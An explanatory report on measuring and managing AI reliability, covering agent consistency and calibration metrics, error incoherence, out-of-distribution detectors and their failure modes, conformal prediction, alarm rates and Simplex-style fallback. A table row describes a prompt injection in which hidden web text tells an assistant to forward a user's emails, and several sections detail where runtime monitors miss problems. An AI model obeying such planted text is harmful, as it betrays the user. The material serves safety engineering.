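Here is how three ways of reporting confidence would score for an assistant that succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 70% on the successes, 50% on the failures | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 100% on the successes, 0% on the failures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

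The confidence levels in the first row match the assistant's accuracy on average but are useless for finding errors. The erratic assistant cannot do better than this if it cannot detect any sign of its failures. The numbers in the second row are badly off, but a nurse who checked everything below 60% would catch every failure. The Brier score still ranks the second row slightly below the first, so a supervisor deciding which cases to check should look at discrimination separately.

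### Measuring reliability in current agents

Rabanser and colleagues combined these scores with others into a profile of twelve metrics. Its four dimensions are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Their "predictability" covers only how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Their "safety" covers only rule-breaking and its severity.

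They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

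Each agent attempted every task five times. The group set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the output, to zero where the models allowed it. The remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding and server load. In further runs, the group reworded the instructions, renamed data fields, or had the test software inject faults such as timeouts into each tool call with a probability of 0.2. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

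The table lists the metrics with the range of scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard. Higher is better throughout.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Agreement between runs on success or failure | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action mix | Similarity in the kinds of action used | 0.77–0.90 |
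| | Action order | Similarity in the sequence of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Stability of cost, time and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of normal accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Share kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Share kept when the wording of the task changes | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
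| | Discrimination | Higher confidence on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Both of the above | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm severity | Mildness of the violations that do occur | 0.39–0.88 |

An overall score averages the consistency, robustness and predictability dimensions, using the Brier score as the measure of predictability. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still get a high average.

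Overall reliability rose only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose a great deal. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run. They chose similar kinds of action each time, but the order varied. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

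Most agents coped well with broken tools, but several lost a good deal of accuracy when someone merely reworded the request. The test's design may partly explain this difference. According to the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a rising chance of success. Agents therefore have to handle a failure in only about 2% of calls, so their high scores with faulty tools are weaker evidence of robustness than the fault rate of 0.2 suggests.

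Calibration improved clearly in newer models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the latest models. The dashboard's Brier scores can also be compared with the score of an agent that ignores the task and always states its own average success rate, *a*. Such an agent would score 1 − *a*(1 − *a*). For the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, this gives 0.84, which is better than its actual score of 0.81. Only three of the 15 agents beat this baseline. A company that has tested an agent knows its average success rate, though the agent itself normally does not. For most of these agents, that single number would have been a better forecast by this measure than the agent's own case-by-case ratings.

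Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, and the dashboard's median harm score of 0.47 corresponds to roughly medium severity. The best agents committed so few violations that their severity scores are based on only a few cases.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the group tried only one scaffold on each. A scaffold is the surrounding software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and a different one might have changed the results. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Running each task only five times also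 makes an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is, because a few runs often agree by luck. The erratic assistant would average 0.71 on this test instead of 0.64.

The published version also corrected an error in the original formula, which gave a score of zero to any task on which the runs disagreed at all. The outcome-consistency range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave in *New Paper*, their blog post about the preprint, is therefore out of date.

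### Newer models on easy questions

The dashboard stops at models from spring 2026. For later models, the closest evidence is Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 short questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants.

In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) reports that the top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They answered every variant correctly on every repeated run for an average of 85.8% of question families, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

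The newest models are therefore still usually right rather than always right, though the gap is small for the best of them. The exam does not test whether they can forecast their own errors. It also cannot show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text. This matters for any system that acts on camera images.

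### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can still differ in whether they fail on the same tasks in every run or on different ones. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that developers should simply make models more capable and let reliability follow. They accept that this holds at perfect accuracy, because a model that never makes a mistake is consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. But they reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep building harder ones.

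The objection has more support than this reply suggests, because an agent with average success rate *a* cannot have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)². The lowest possible score is 0.64 at 90% accuracy, 0.96 at 99% and 0.996 at 99.9%, so the room for inconsistency shrinks quickly as accuracy rises. On the dashboard, the six most accurate agents also have the six highest overall reliability scores. This is partly because the Brier score tends to rise with accuracy even when an agent cannot tell its successes from its failures.

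In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They also expect each tenfold cut in errors to be as hard as the last. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and models have improved quickly since they made it. But even at 99.9% accuracy, an insulin assistant that makes a thousand dosing decisions a day across a hospital would average one error a day.

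Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the errors are, which accuracy does not measure. In an example from the same appendices, two file-management agents both complete 80% of their tasks, but one occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other occasionally deletes documents permanently. Accuracy on a benchmark also does not guarantee accuracy under other conditions, as the results with reworded instructions show. Greater capability reduces the problem, but an unsupervised operator would have to be far more capable before its reliability no longer needed to be measured separately.

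### Systematic and incoherent errors

The steady and erratic assistants are extremes, and real models mix the two kinds of error. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the mixture by adapting a standard idea from statistics. They run one model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the right answer. Variance is the scatter of individual runs around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when every mistake is systematic, to 1, when every mistake is inconsistent.

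If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a task with success rate *p* has a squared bias of (1 − *p*)² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which add up to the failure rate, 1 − *p*. The erratic assistant has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09 on each task, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. The steady assistant has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. Outcome consistency, (2*p* − 1)², gives the same information about scatter as the variance, because it equals 1 minus four times the variance.

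Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could have explained this. The researchers therefore compared shorter and longer runs on the same question. The longer runs were still clearly more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

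The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became more systematic. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or increased, but the trend was noisy. Because error-incoherence is a share of total error, it can rise while errors of both kinds become rarer, so a higher value does not mean the model is more erratic overall. For example, if a model's error falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while the incoherent share rises from 50% to 80%, its incoherent error still falls from 0.2 to 0.08.

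Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged, as theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually cannot return to the starting point and try again. Small deviations can build up over a long series of actions. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, but in a dynamic environment the extra time can lead to accidents, as the simulated street collisions showed.

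Hägele and colleagues expect from these results that failures of very capable AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction goes well beyond the data, since the main models date from 2025 and all the measures of bias come from tasks with a known right answer. They also warn that systematic error could dominate where developers train a model towards the wrong objective. It is safer for fail-safe design to assume that both kinds of failure will occur. Testing can find systematic errors before deployment, at least in situations that the testers think of, but incoherent errors need protection that works during operation.

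### Forecasting where a system will work

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that nobody can make a general-purpose system work for every input, but that it may be enough to forecast where the system will work and where it will fail. The paper sets out a research programme with this aim.

The paper illustrates this with six self-driving cars that all have an average success score of 62.5%. Car A's success depends on how winding the road is, so a passenger could plan safe trips using only a map. Car B's success depends on how foggy it is. Predicting the success of cars C and D requires knowing both conditions, and cars E and F show no simple pattern even when both are known.

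How predictable a system is therefore depends on who is doing the predicting and with what information. In its simplest form, the paper's definition is:

unpredictability = the minimum, over all forecasters *q* in *F*, of the average of *S*(*q*(*i*, *s*, *u*), *v*)

Here *i* is the task, *s* the system, *u* the user and *v* the actual result, such as success or failure. *F* is the set of forecasters that the available data and computing power allow. *S* is a penalty for wrong forecasts, such as the squared error. Unpredictability is the penalty that remains for the best forecaster in *F*. For the steady assistant, it is zero once the forecaster knows which tasks the assistant fails at. For the erratic assistant, it is 0.09, and further study will not reduce it unless the apparent randomness has a cause that someone can observe.

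A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so the programme aims to balance predictability and performance. Sometimes this favours the weaker system. In a competition for navigation agents, Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable, and the paper suggests that Juohmaru could be the better choice.

A good forecaster also makes it possible to define a validity envelope, the largest set of conditions in which the system is expected to succeed at a required rate and the forecasts are accurate enough to trust. An operational design domain is similar, but it is based on the designers' intentions rather than test results. For the insulin assistant, the envelope might exclude dialysis patients because the assistant failed on them in tests, even if its designers had not thought to exclude them.

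The forecaster can be the system itself, a separate model or a person. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers used four versions of GPT-3 to reformat data and trained a small separate model, called an assessor, to predict which attempts would fail. Rejecting tasks that the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. GPT-3's own confidence was a somewhat better forecast, with an average squared error of 0.096 for the largest version against 0.125 for the assessor, but the assessor could make its forecast before GPT-3 ran.

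That difference in timing matters more for an agent than for a program that reformats data. The agents tested by Rabanser and colleagues rated their confidence after finishing the task, when the refund had already gone out. A slightly less accurate forecast before the action may be much more useful than a better one afterwards, particularly if the system uses it to decide whether to abstain.

People are weak forecasters, even when they have useful information. A 2024 paper in *Nature* examined language models from the GPT and LLaMA families as they became larger and better at following instructions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which shares several authors with that paper, reports that human ratings of a question's difficulty were a good predictor of whether a model would answer it correctly, but that people did not use difficulty well when they tried to spot and reject wrong answers.

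Those models are several generations old, and difficulty may now be a less useful guide. The questions in the exam by Kelly and colleagues are designed to be easy for people, but models that do advanced mathematics still get some of them wrong. A nurse who has watched an assistant solve a hard dosing problem might reasonably expect it to read a chart correctly, and could be wrong.

An assessor trained on test results can pick up patterns that people miss. But it learns only from cases someone has already tested, so its forecasts are least trustworthy for inputs unlike those cases.

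## Recognising an unexpected input

A system needs a way to detect inputs unlike those in its training data or tests. Most designs use a runtime monitor, a component that checks the system's inputs, outputs or state during operation and raises an alarm.

### Kinds of unexpected input

An input can be unexpected because the designers did not specify it or because the training data did not adequately represent it. The table sorts such inputs by cause. The examples of the growing crop and the Chinese sign come from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a survey for safety engineers. The other examples are invented.

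| Kind | Example | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | A glucose sensor sticks and repeats 6.2 for an hour | Readings that never vary |
| Corruption | Rain on the lens blurs a car's camera image | Disagreement with another sensor |
| Gradual drift | A crop grows until the field no longer resembles a farm robot's training images | Statistics over weeks, since each day looks like the one before |
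| New kind of object | Electric scooters appear in a city after the training images were taken | Distance from every known class |
| Familiar things in a new combination | A lorry carries a stop sign along a motorway | A check on how objects relate, since each one is familiar |
| Stale information | An assistant doses by a body weight recorded last year | The date of the record |
| Deliberate manipulation | Hidden text on a web page tells an assistant to forward the user's emails | The source of the instruction |
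| Departure from the operational design domain | A car built for European roads meets a Chinese traffic sign | A check against the stated conditions |

No single check covers every case in the table. A timestamp check catches an old body weight but misses a stuck sensor, because the sensor's readings all have current timestamps. Some deviation from the training data is also normal. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) expect slight deviations in physical systems because of signal noise, production tolerances and recalibration. They add that even minor changes in the data can have a large effect on a learned model, which attackers can exploit.

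Many detectors examine only the input, *x*, and have no access to the correct answer, *y*. They can detect a covariate shift, in which *p(x)* changes but *p(y|x)*, the relation between inputs and correct answers, does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change. Suppose the hospital switches to insulin that is twice as concentrated. The right volume to pump halves, but the glucose readings look the same as before, so a detector that uses only the readings cannot find the change.

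### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An out-of-distribution input is unlike those drawn from the model's training distribution. A model can still handle such an input well, so "out of distribution" does not mean "unsafe", although Hodge and colleagues found that some researchers treat the terms as equivalent. The survey repeats the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work equally well under a black ceiling, but a neural network often becomes highly uncertain there.

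A model can also give wrong answers on familiar inputs. It may never have learned to recognise a traffic sign that appears in its training images. The steady insulin assistant in the earlier example fails on dialysis patients no matter how many of them are in its training data.

A monitor can therefore try to detect inputs that are unlike the training data or predict when the output will be wrong. Predicting wrong outputs matters more for preventing harm, but detecting unfamiliar inputs still matters to a safety engineer because evidence that a system is safe applies only to the conditions in which it was gathered. Tests under other ceilings, for example, don't show that a robot is safe under a black one, although it may be.

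### How a detector scores an input

A network that sorts images into pedestrians, cyclists and cars first reduces each image to a list of numbers called features, then computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. A detector turns the features or logits into a single number and compares it with a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass.

The simplest number is softmax confidence. Softmax converts the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1, and the detector takes the largest:

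confidence = max over *k* of exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

For logits of 6, 2 and 1, the confidence is 97.6%. For logits of 2, −2 and −3, it is also 97.6%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

energy = −log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The energy is −6.02 for the first image and −2.02 for the second. Lower energy indicates a more familiar input, so this detector would rate the second image as more likely to be unexpected, even though the network's confidence is the same for both.

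Other detectors measure distance in feature space. During training, pedestrians form one cluster of features, cyclists another and cars a third. The detector finds how far a new image's features, *f*, lie from the centre *μ*_c of the nearest cluster. The usual measure, Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how widely the features normally vary, using their covariance matrix Σ:

*d*² = min over *c* of (*f* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*_c)

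Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4. An image 4 units from the centre on the second feature has a *d*² of 1, which is unremarkable, but an image 4 units from the centre on the first has a *d*² of 16.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Suppose all four networks in an ensemble give an image a 50% chance of showing a cyclist and a 50% chance of showing a pedestrian. The image is probably ambiguous. If two networks are certain it is a cyclist and two are certain it is a pedestrian, the average is again 50–50, but now the training data have not settled the question. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, separates the two cases:

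disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

The result is 0 bits for the ambiguous image and 1 bit for the disputed one.

### What the scores miss

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that none of these numbers measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two. If an aeroplane has some of those features, the network may confidently classify it as a dog.

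In tests of 14 image models, logit-based scores, including softmax confidence and energy, accepted on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images as familiar at the usual threshold. Distance-based scores were not reliably better. When a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs, Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the same measure as discrimination, but here it compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, and 0.5 is again guesswork. The network had never needed to learn the features that distinguish a dog from a cat. Ensembles can fail because, as their networks are trained on more familiar data, they come to agree with one another even on inputs that are still unfamiliar.

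The obvious remedies helped only partly. Training a network to be uncertain about sample outliers improved detection on most tests with new kinds of object, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Larger models learned richer features, but on a hard set of unfamiliar images, even an ideal detector using the largest tested model's features would have had an AUROC below 0.95.

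Li and colleagues are right that these out-of-distribution detection methods do not actually test whether an input comes from another distribution. For safety, though, whether it does is only a proxy for whether the output will cause harm, and the model's uncertainty may sometimes be a better proxy. Either way, the network's confident labelling of an aeroplane as a dog remains a problem.

### Limits that more data cannot remove

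A detector usually learns from familiar examples alone and must then cope with whatever else turns up. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when this is possible in principle. They measure a detector *h* by its risk:

*R*_α(*h*) = (1 − α) × *R*_in(*h*) + α × *R*_out(*h*)

*R*_in is the error on familiar inputs, *R*_out is the error on unfamiliar ones, and α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, which nobody knows in advance. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest risk that detectors of its type can achieve. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

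If those combinations are unrestricted, detection is not learnable for any useful class of detectors, because correct and erroneous readings can overlap. For example, a glucose sensor can produce identical readings when a sleeping patient's glucose is falling and when a patient is lying on the sensor. Whether to treat such a reading as an error depends on how often each case occurs, which cannot be learned from a record of correct readings.

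Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when no input belongs to both groups. Roughly, any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and one cannot tell from the examples whether a gap contains familiar inputs that have not appeared yet or unfamiliar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a journal extension, proves similar limits for AUROC, so choosing a better threshold would not solve the problem.

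In theory, detection can also work when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a detector can be learned if a known minimum distance separates the two groups, under a somewhat weaker definition of learning that sets no fixed limit on the number of examples needed. The detector can accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate.

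These are worst-case results, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do better because real data are easier to handle. Even so, the theorems mean that a manufacturer cannot show that a detector will catch every kind of unexpected input. It can only show that the detector catches particular kinds, such as fog or unknown road signs, at a stated rate.

### Selective prediction

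Selective prediction lets a model abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In a hypothetical example, an assistant would get 10 of 100 cases wrong if it answered them all, and it drops its least confident answers first.

| Coverage | Cases answered | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
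| 100% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 90% | 90 | 5 | 5.6% |
| 70% | 70 | 2 | 2.9% |
| 50% | 50 | 1 | 2.0% |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every threshold. If confidence is unrelated to errors, the curve is flat at 10%, and abstaining only reduces the work done. If confidence separates successes from failures perfectly, the risk is zero up to 90% coverage. This assistant lies in between. As the threshold rises, the last error to remain is one the assistant is confident about, so removing it might mean refusing nearly everything.

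The curve is based on the test cases and may not hold for others. A threshold that gave 70% coverage in testing might give 40% during a flu outbreak, leaving nurses to handle the other 60% when they have less time than usual.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a range of answers instead of one answer, with a guarantee on how often the range will contain the truth. In its common form, an assistant that forecasts glucose half an hour ahead would use it like this:

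1. Set aside *n* past cases that played no part in training.
2. Find the size of the forecast error in each case.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the acceptable share of misses. Call this error *q*.
4. For a new patient, report the forecast plus or minus *q*.

With 99 past cases and δ = 10%, *k* is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest error is 1.2 mmol/L. A forecast of 4.8 then becomes a range of 3.6 to 6.0, which extends below 3.9, a common threshold for low glucose. The assistant would have a reason to call the nurse, which the forecast alone would not have provided.

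The range is guaranteed to contain the true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This probability is called coverage, a term also used for the share of cases answered. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, because a poor model gets wider ranges. The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the old cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

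A changing environment breaks the assumption that cases are exchangeable. Suppose a new group of patients takes steroids and every forecast error doubles. A range of ±1.2 now contains the true value only as often as ±0.6 did before, which might be 60% of the time, but the assistant still reports 90%. The assistant's own doses also affect later readings, so its cases are not exchangeable even when the patient group stays the same. Some versions of the method widen the range after each miss, which can restore the average over a long run. But they need the true value soon after each forecast, and they adjust only after misses have occurred.

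The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. A 90% range could be wrong for every patient with kidney disease and still meet the guarantee, if those patients make up no more than a tenth of cases and the range is right for everyone else.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is beyond the model, and a detector catches 95% of these while raising a false alarm on 5% of the others. These rates may sound good, but out of a million inputs they give the following:

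| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model | 950 | 50 |
| Within the model's ability | 49,950 | 949,050 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are real, or about 2%. The example uses a 5% false-alarm rate because that is what the usual research threshold produces. At that rate, a detector checking ten camera images a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

An alarm that is correct 2% of the time is still informative, because a problem is about 19 times as likely after it sounds as before. That is enough to justify a minor, reversible response, such as taking another reading or easing off the accelerator, but not an emergency stop on a motorway or waking a nurse several times an hour. Hodge and colleagues consider missed detections the more important error in safety-critical use, but warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and lead operators to distrust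 it.

Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real much more than catching the last few real cases does. Catching all 1,000 real cases would leave that share at about 2%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Designers can also require a second detector to agree. If that detector has the same error rates and its errors are independent, 27% of joint alarms are real, but missed cases rise from 50 to about 98. Requiring several alarms in a row from one detector helps less than it seems to, because successive camera images are nearly identical and tend to cause the same mistake. Waiting for the repeated alarms also uses up reaction time.

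The share of alarms that are real also depends on the circumstances. If 1 in 10 inputs in thick fog is beyond what the model can handle, 68% of the same detector's alarms are real. An alarm should therefore count for more when other evidence, such as a weather report, already suggests trouble.

### From a detector to a safer system

Hodge and colleagues review techniques for every stage of development and conclude that detection will be vital for autonomous systems, but that a detector's accuracy does not show that a system is safe. They recommend that engineers specify false-alarm and detection rates in advance instead of asking for a "robust" detector. They also want monitors that work over different timescales, since a warehouse light can fail instantly while a crop changes over months.

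The survey identifies several unsolved problems. Detectors are much worse at finding unexpected inputs that resemble familiar ones than at finding obviously strange ones. Few detectors ignore differences that are irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of a ceiling. Very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer give its maximum running time, which vehicle designers need to know.

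Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, traced a detector's output through to a decision. They simulated a platoon, in which automated vehicles follow a lead vehicle at a set distance, and gave it a neural network that reads traffic signs. A method called SafeML checked each reading. When the network identified a 60 km/h sign, for example, SafeML compared the image's pixel values with those of the training images for that sign, separately for red, green and blue. It then used resampling to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. If the probability was 1% or less for any colour, it flagged the reading as unreliable.

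A Bayesian network, which combines uncertain evidence into probabilities, used the flag, speed, distance and sensor quality to calculate the probabilities of six states. These ranged from fully safe to one requiring a fallback to a simpler form of cruise control. The table shows the two extremes.

| Situation | Fully safe | Fallback needed |
|---|---|---|
| No flag, speed within the limit as read | 42% | 4% |
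| No flag, speed over the limit as read | 10% | 4% |
| Flag, speed within the limit as read | 2% | 54% |
| Flag, speed over the limit as read | 3% | 42% |

When the network misread a sign and the vehicle was speeding, the system without SafeML still rated "fully safe" as the most likely state. With SafeML, its flag alone made fallback the most likely state, even when speed and distance looked normal.

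That shows a flag can change a decision, but not that the flag is right. The 54% comes from probabilities built into the Bayesian network, so it is the same whenever the flag and speed check are the same. In two of the eight flagged examples, the sign-recognition network had read the sign correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues regard these false alarms as harmless because the fallback is safe, but they focused on misread signs and did not measure how often SafeML would flag the correctly read signs that make up most of a journey. A single photograph also tends to have a narrower range of brightness than a class of photographs pooled together, so the comparison may flag many ordinary images. They also treated misread images as potentially out of distribution, although all the images came from one collection, which blurs the distinction between an unfamiliar image and a misread one.

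### Language models and agents

Unexpected inputs are easiest to detect when a language model has a narrow job. A program trained to summarise BBC articles should detect when it receives something else. In one failure, such a program received CNN articles and produced the "summary" that all images are copyrighted. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) points out that many detectors average the features of all the tokens, the word fragments a model processes, which can hide what is unusual. If familiar texts have one token with features (1, 1) and one with (−1, −1), while strange texts have one with (−1, 1) and one with (1, −1), both kinds average to (0, 0).

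Their method learns which tokens to give weight to. It reduced the share of unfamiliar texts that passed as familiar from 27.84% to 4.67% for the summariser, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% for an English-to-French translation system. Adapting a general model to the task has mixed effects. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that training on familiar data can improve detection, while Hodge and colleagues cite evidence that it can make detectors less robust.

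It is hard to say what counts as unfamiliar to a general-purpose assistant, because its training text is enormous and often secret. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses detectors of unfamiliar inputs to look for wrong answers instead. One of its scores measures how close the model came to choosing a different token at each step, averaged over the answer. On commonsense and mathematical reasoning, this score had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.70 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. It added less than a millisecond per token, which suits a dynamic environment. But even at 0.78, it misranks more than one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the main tests used models with only 3 and 7 billion parameters.

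This kind of score requires access to the model's internal values, which users of a commercial model often lack. They can instead ask the model how confident it is, but *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a deployed on-device model, found that stated confidence averaged about 99% and distinguished right from wrong answers barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53 on factual questions and 0.52 on reasoning). Comparing several sampled answers worked clearly better than any quick signal from a single answer, but took longer.

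Even with access to a model's internals, detecting an unfamiliar input is different from detecting a wrong answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal values, to recognise errors planted in a chain of arithmetic. The probes found the corrupted steps almost perfectly, but their output did not help predict whether the final answer would be right.

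An agent also has to judge whether it can complete a task before it starts, when it has no answer to check. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks from the description alone. All were overconfident. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41. The models lowered their estimates for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

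Training can improve these forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in text-based simulated environments, rewarding it for stating confidence that matched its eventual results. The model became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, without becoming worse at the tasks. It did not become better at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. This kind of training could therefore help with an assistant that consistently fails the same tasks, but it would do little for one whose results vary between attempts.

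## Switching from the AI to a fallback

Predicting a failure prevents harm only if something safer takes over in time. The standard design is runtime assurance, in which a monitor passes control from a complex component to a simpler, trusted one before the system becomes unsafe. It suits learned components because it doesn't require proving anything about their internal workings.

### The Simplex architecture

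The best-known version is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It has four parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify
- a simple backup controller, which performs less well but which engineers have verified
- a monitor, which tracks the state of the system and the complex controller's commands
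- switching logic, which determines whose commands reach the machine

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose a team has a slow program that it can prove correct and a fast one that it cannot. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a short check tests whether the list is in order, which takes much less work than sorting it. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct even if the fast program contains mistakes.

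A steering command is harder to check, because nobody can tell at that moment whether it is the best one. Sha's solution is for the switching logic to let the command through only if the backup could still stabilise the system afterwards.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is sophisticated and performs better over a wide range of conditions. The secondary one uses control laws from the older 747, which engineers had more than 25 years to understand. The aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle while the normal one is in use.

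The complex component can also be a person. After major surgery, some patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button on a pump. Nobody can verify how the patient will behave, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. Pumps achieve this by limiting the dose per hour.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that engineers do not have to verify the safety mechanism again when the complex controller changes. This is a considerable advantage for AI models, which companies often retrain. But they think engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller. A very bad controller would leave the backup in charge most of the time.

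### Switching while the backup can still cope

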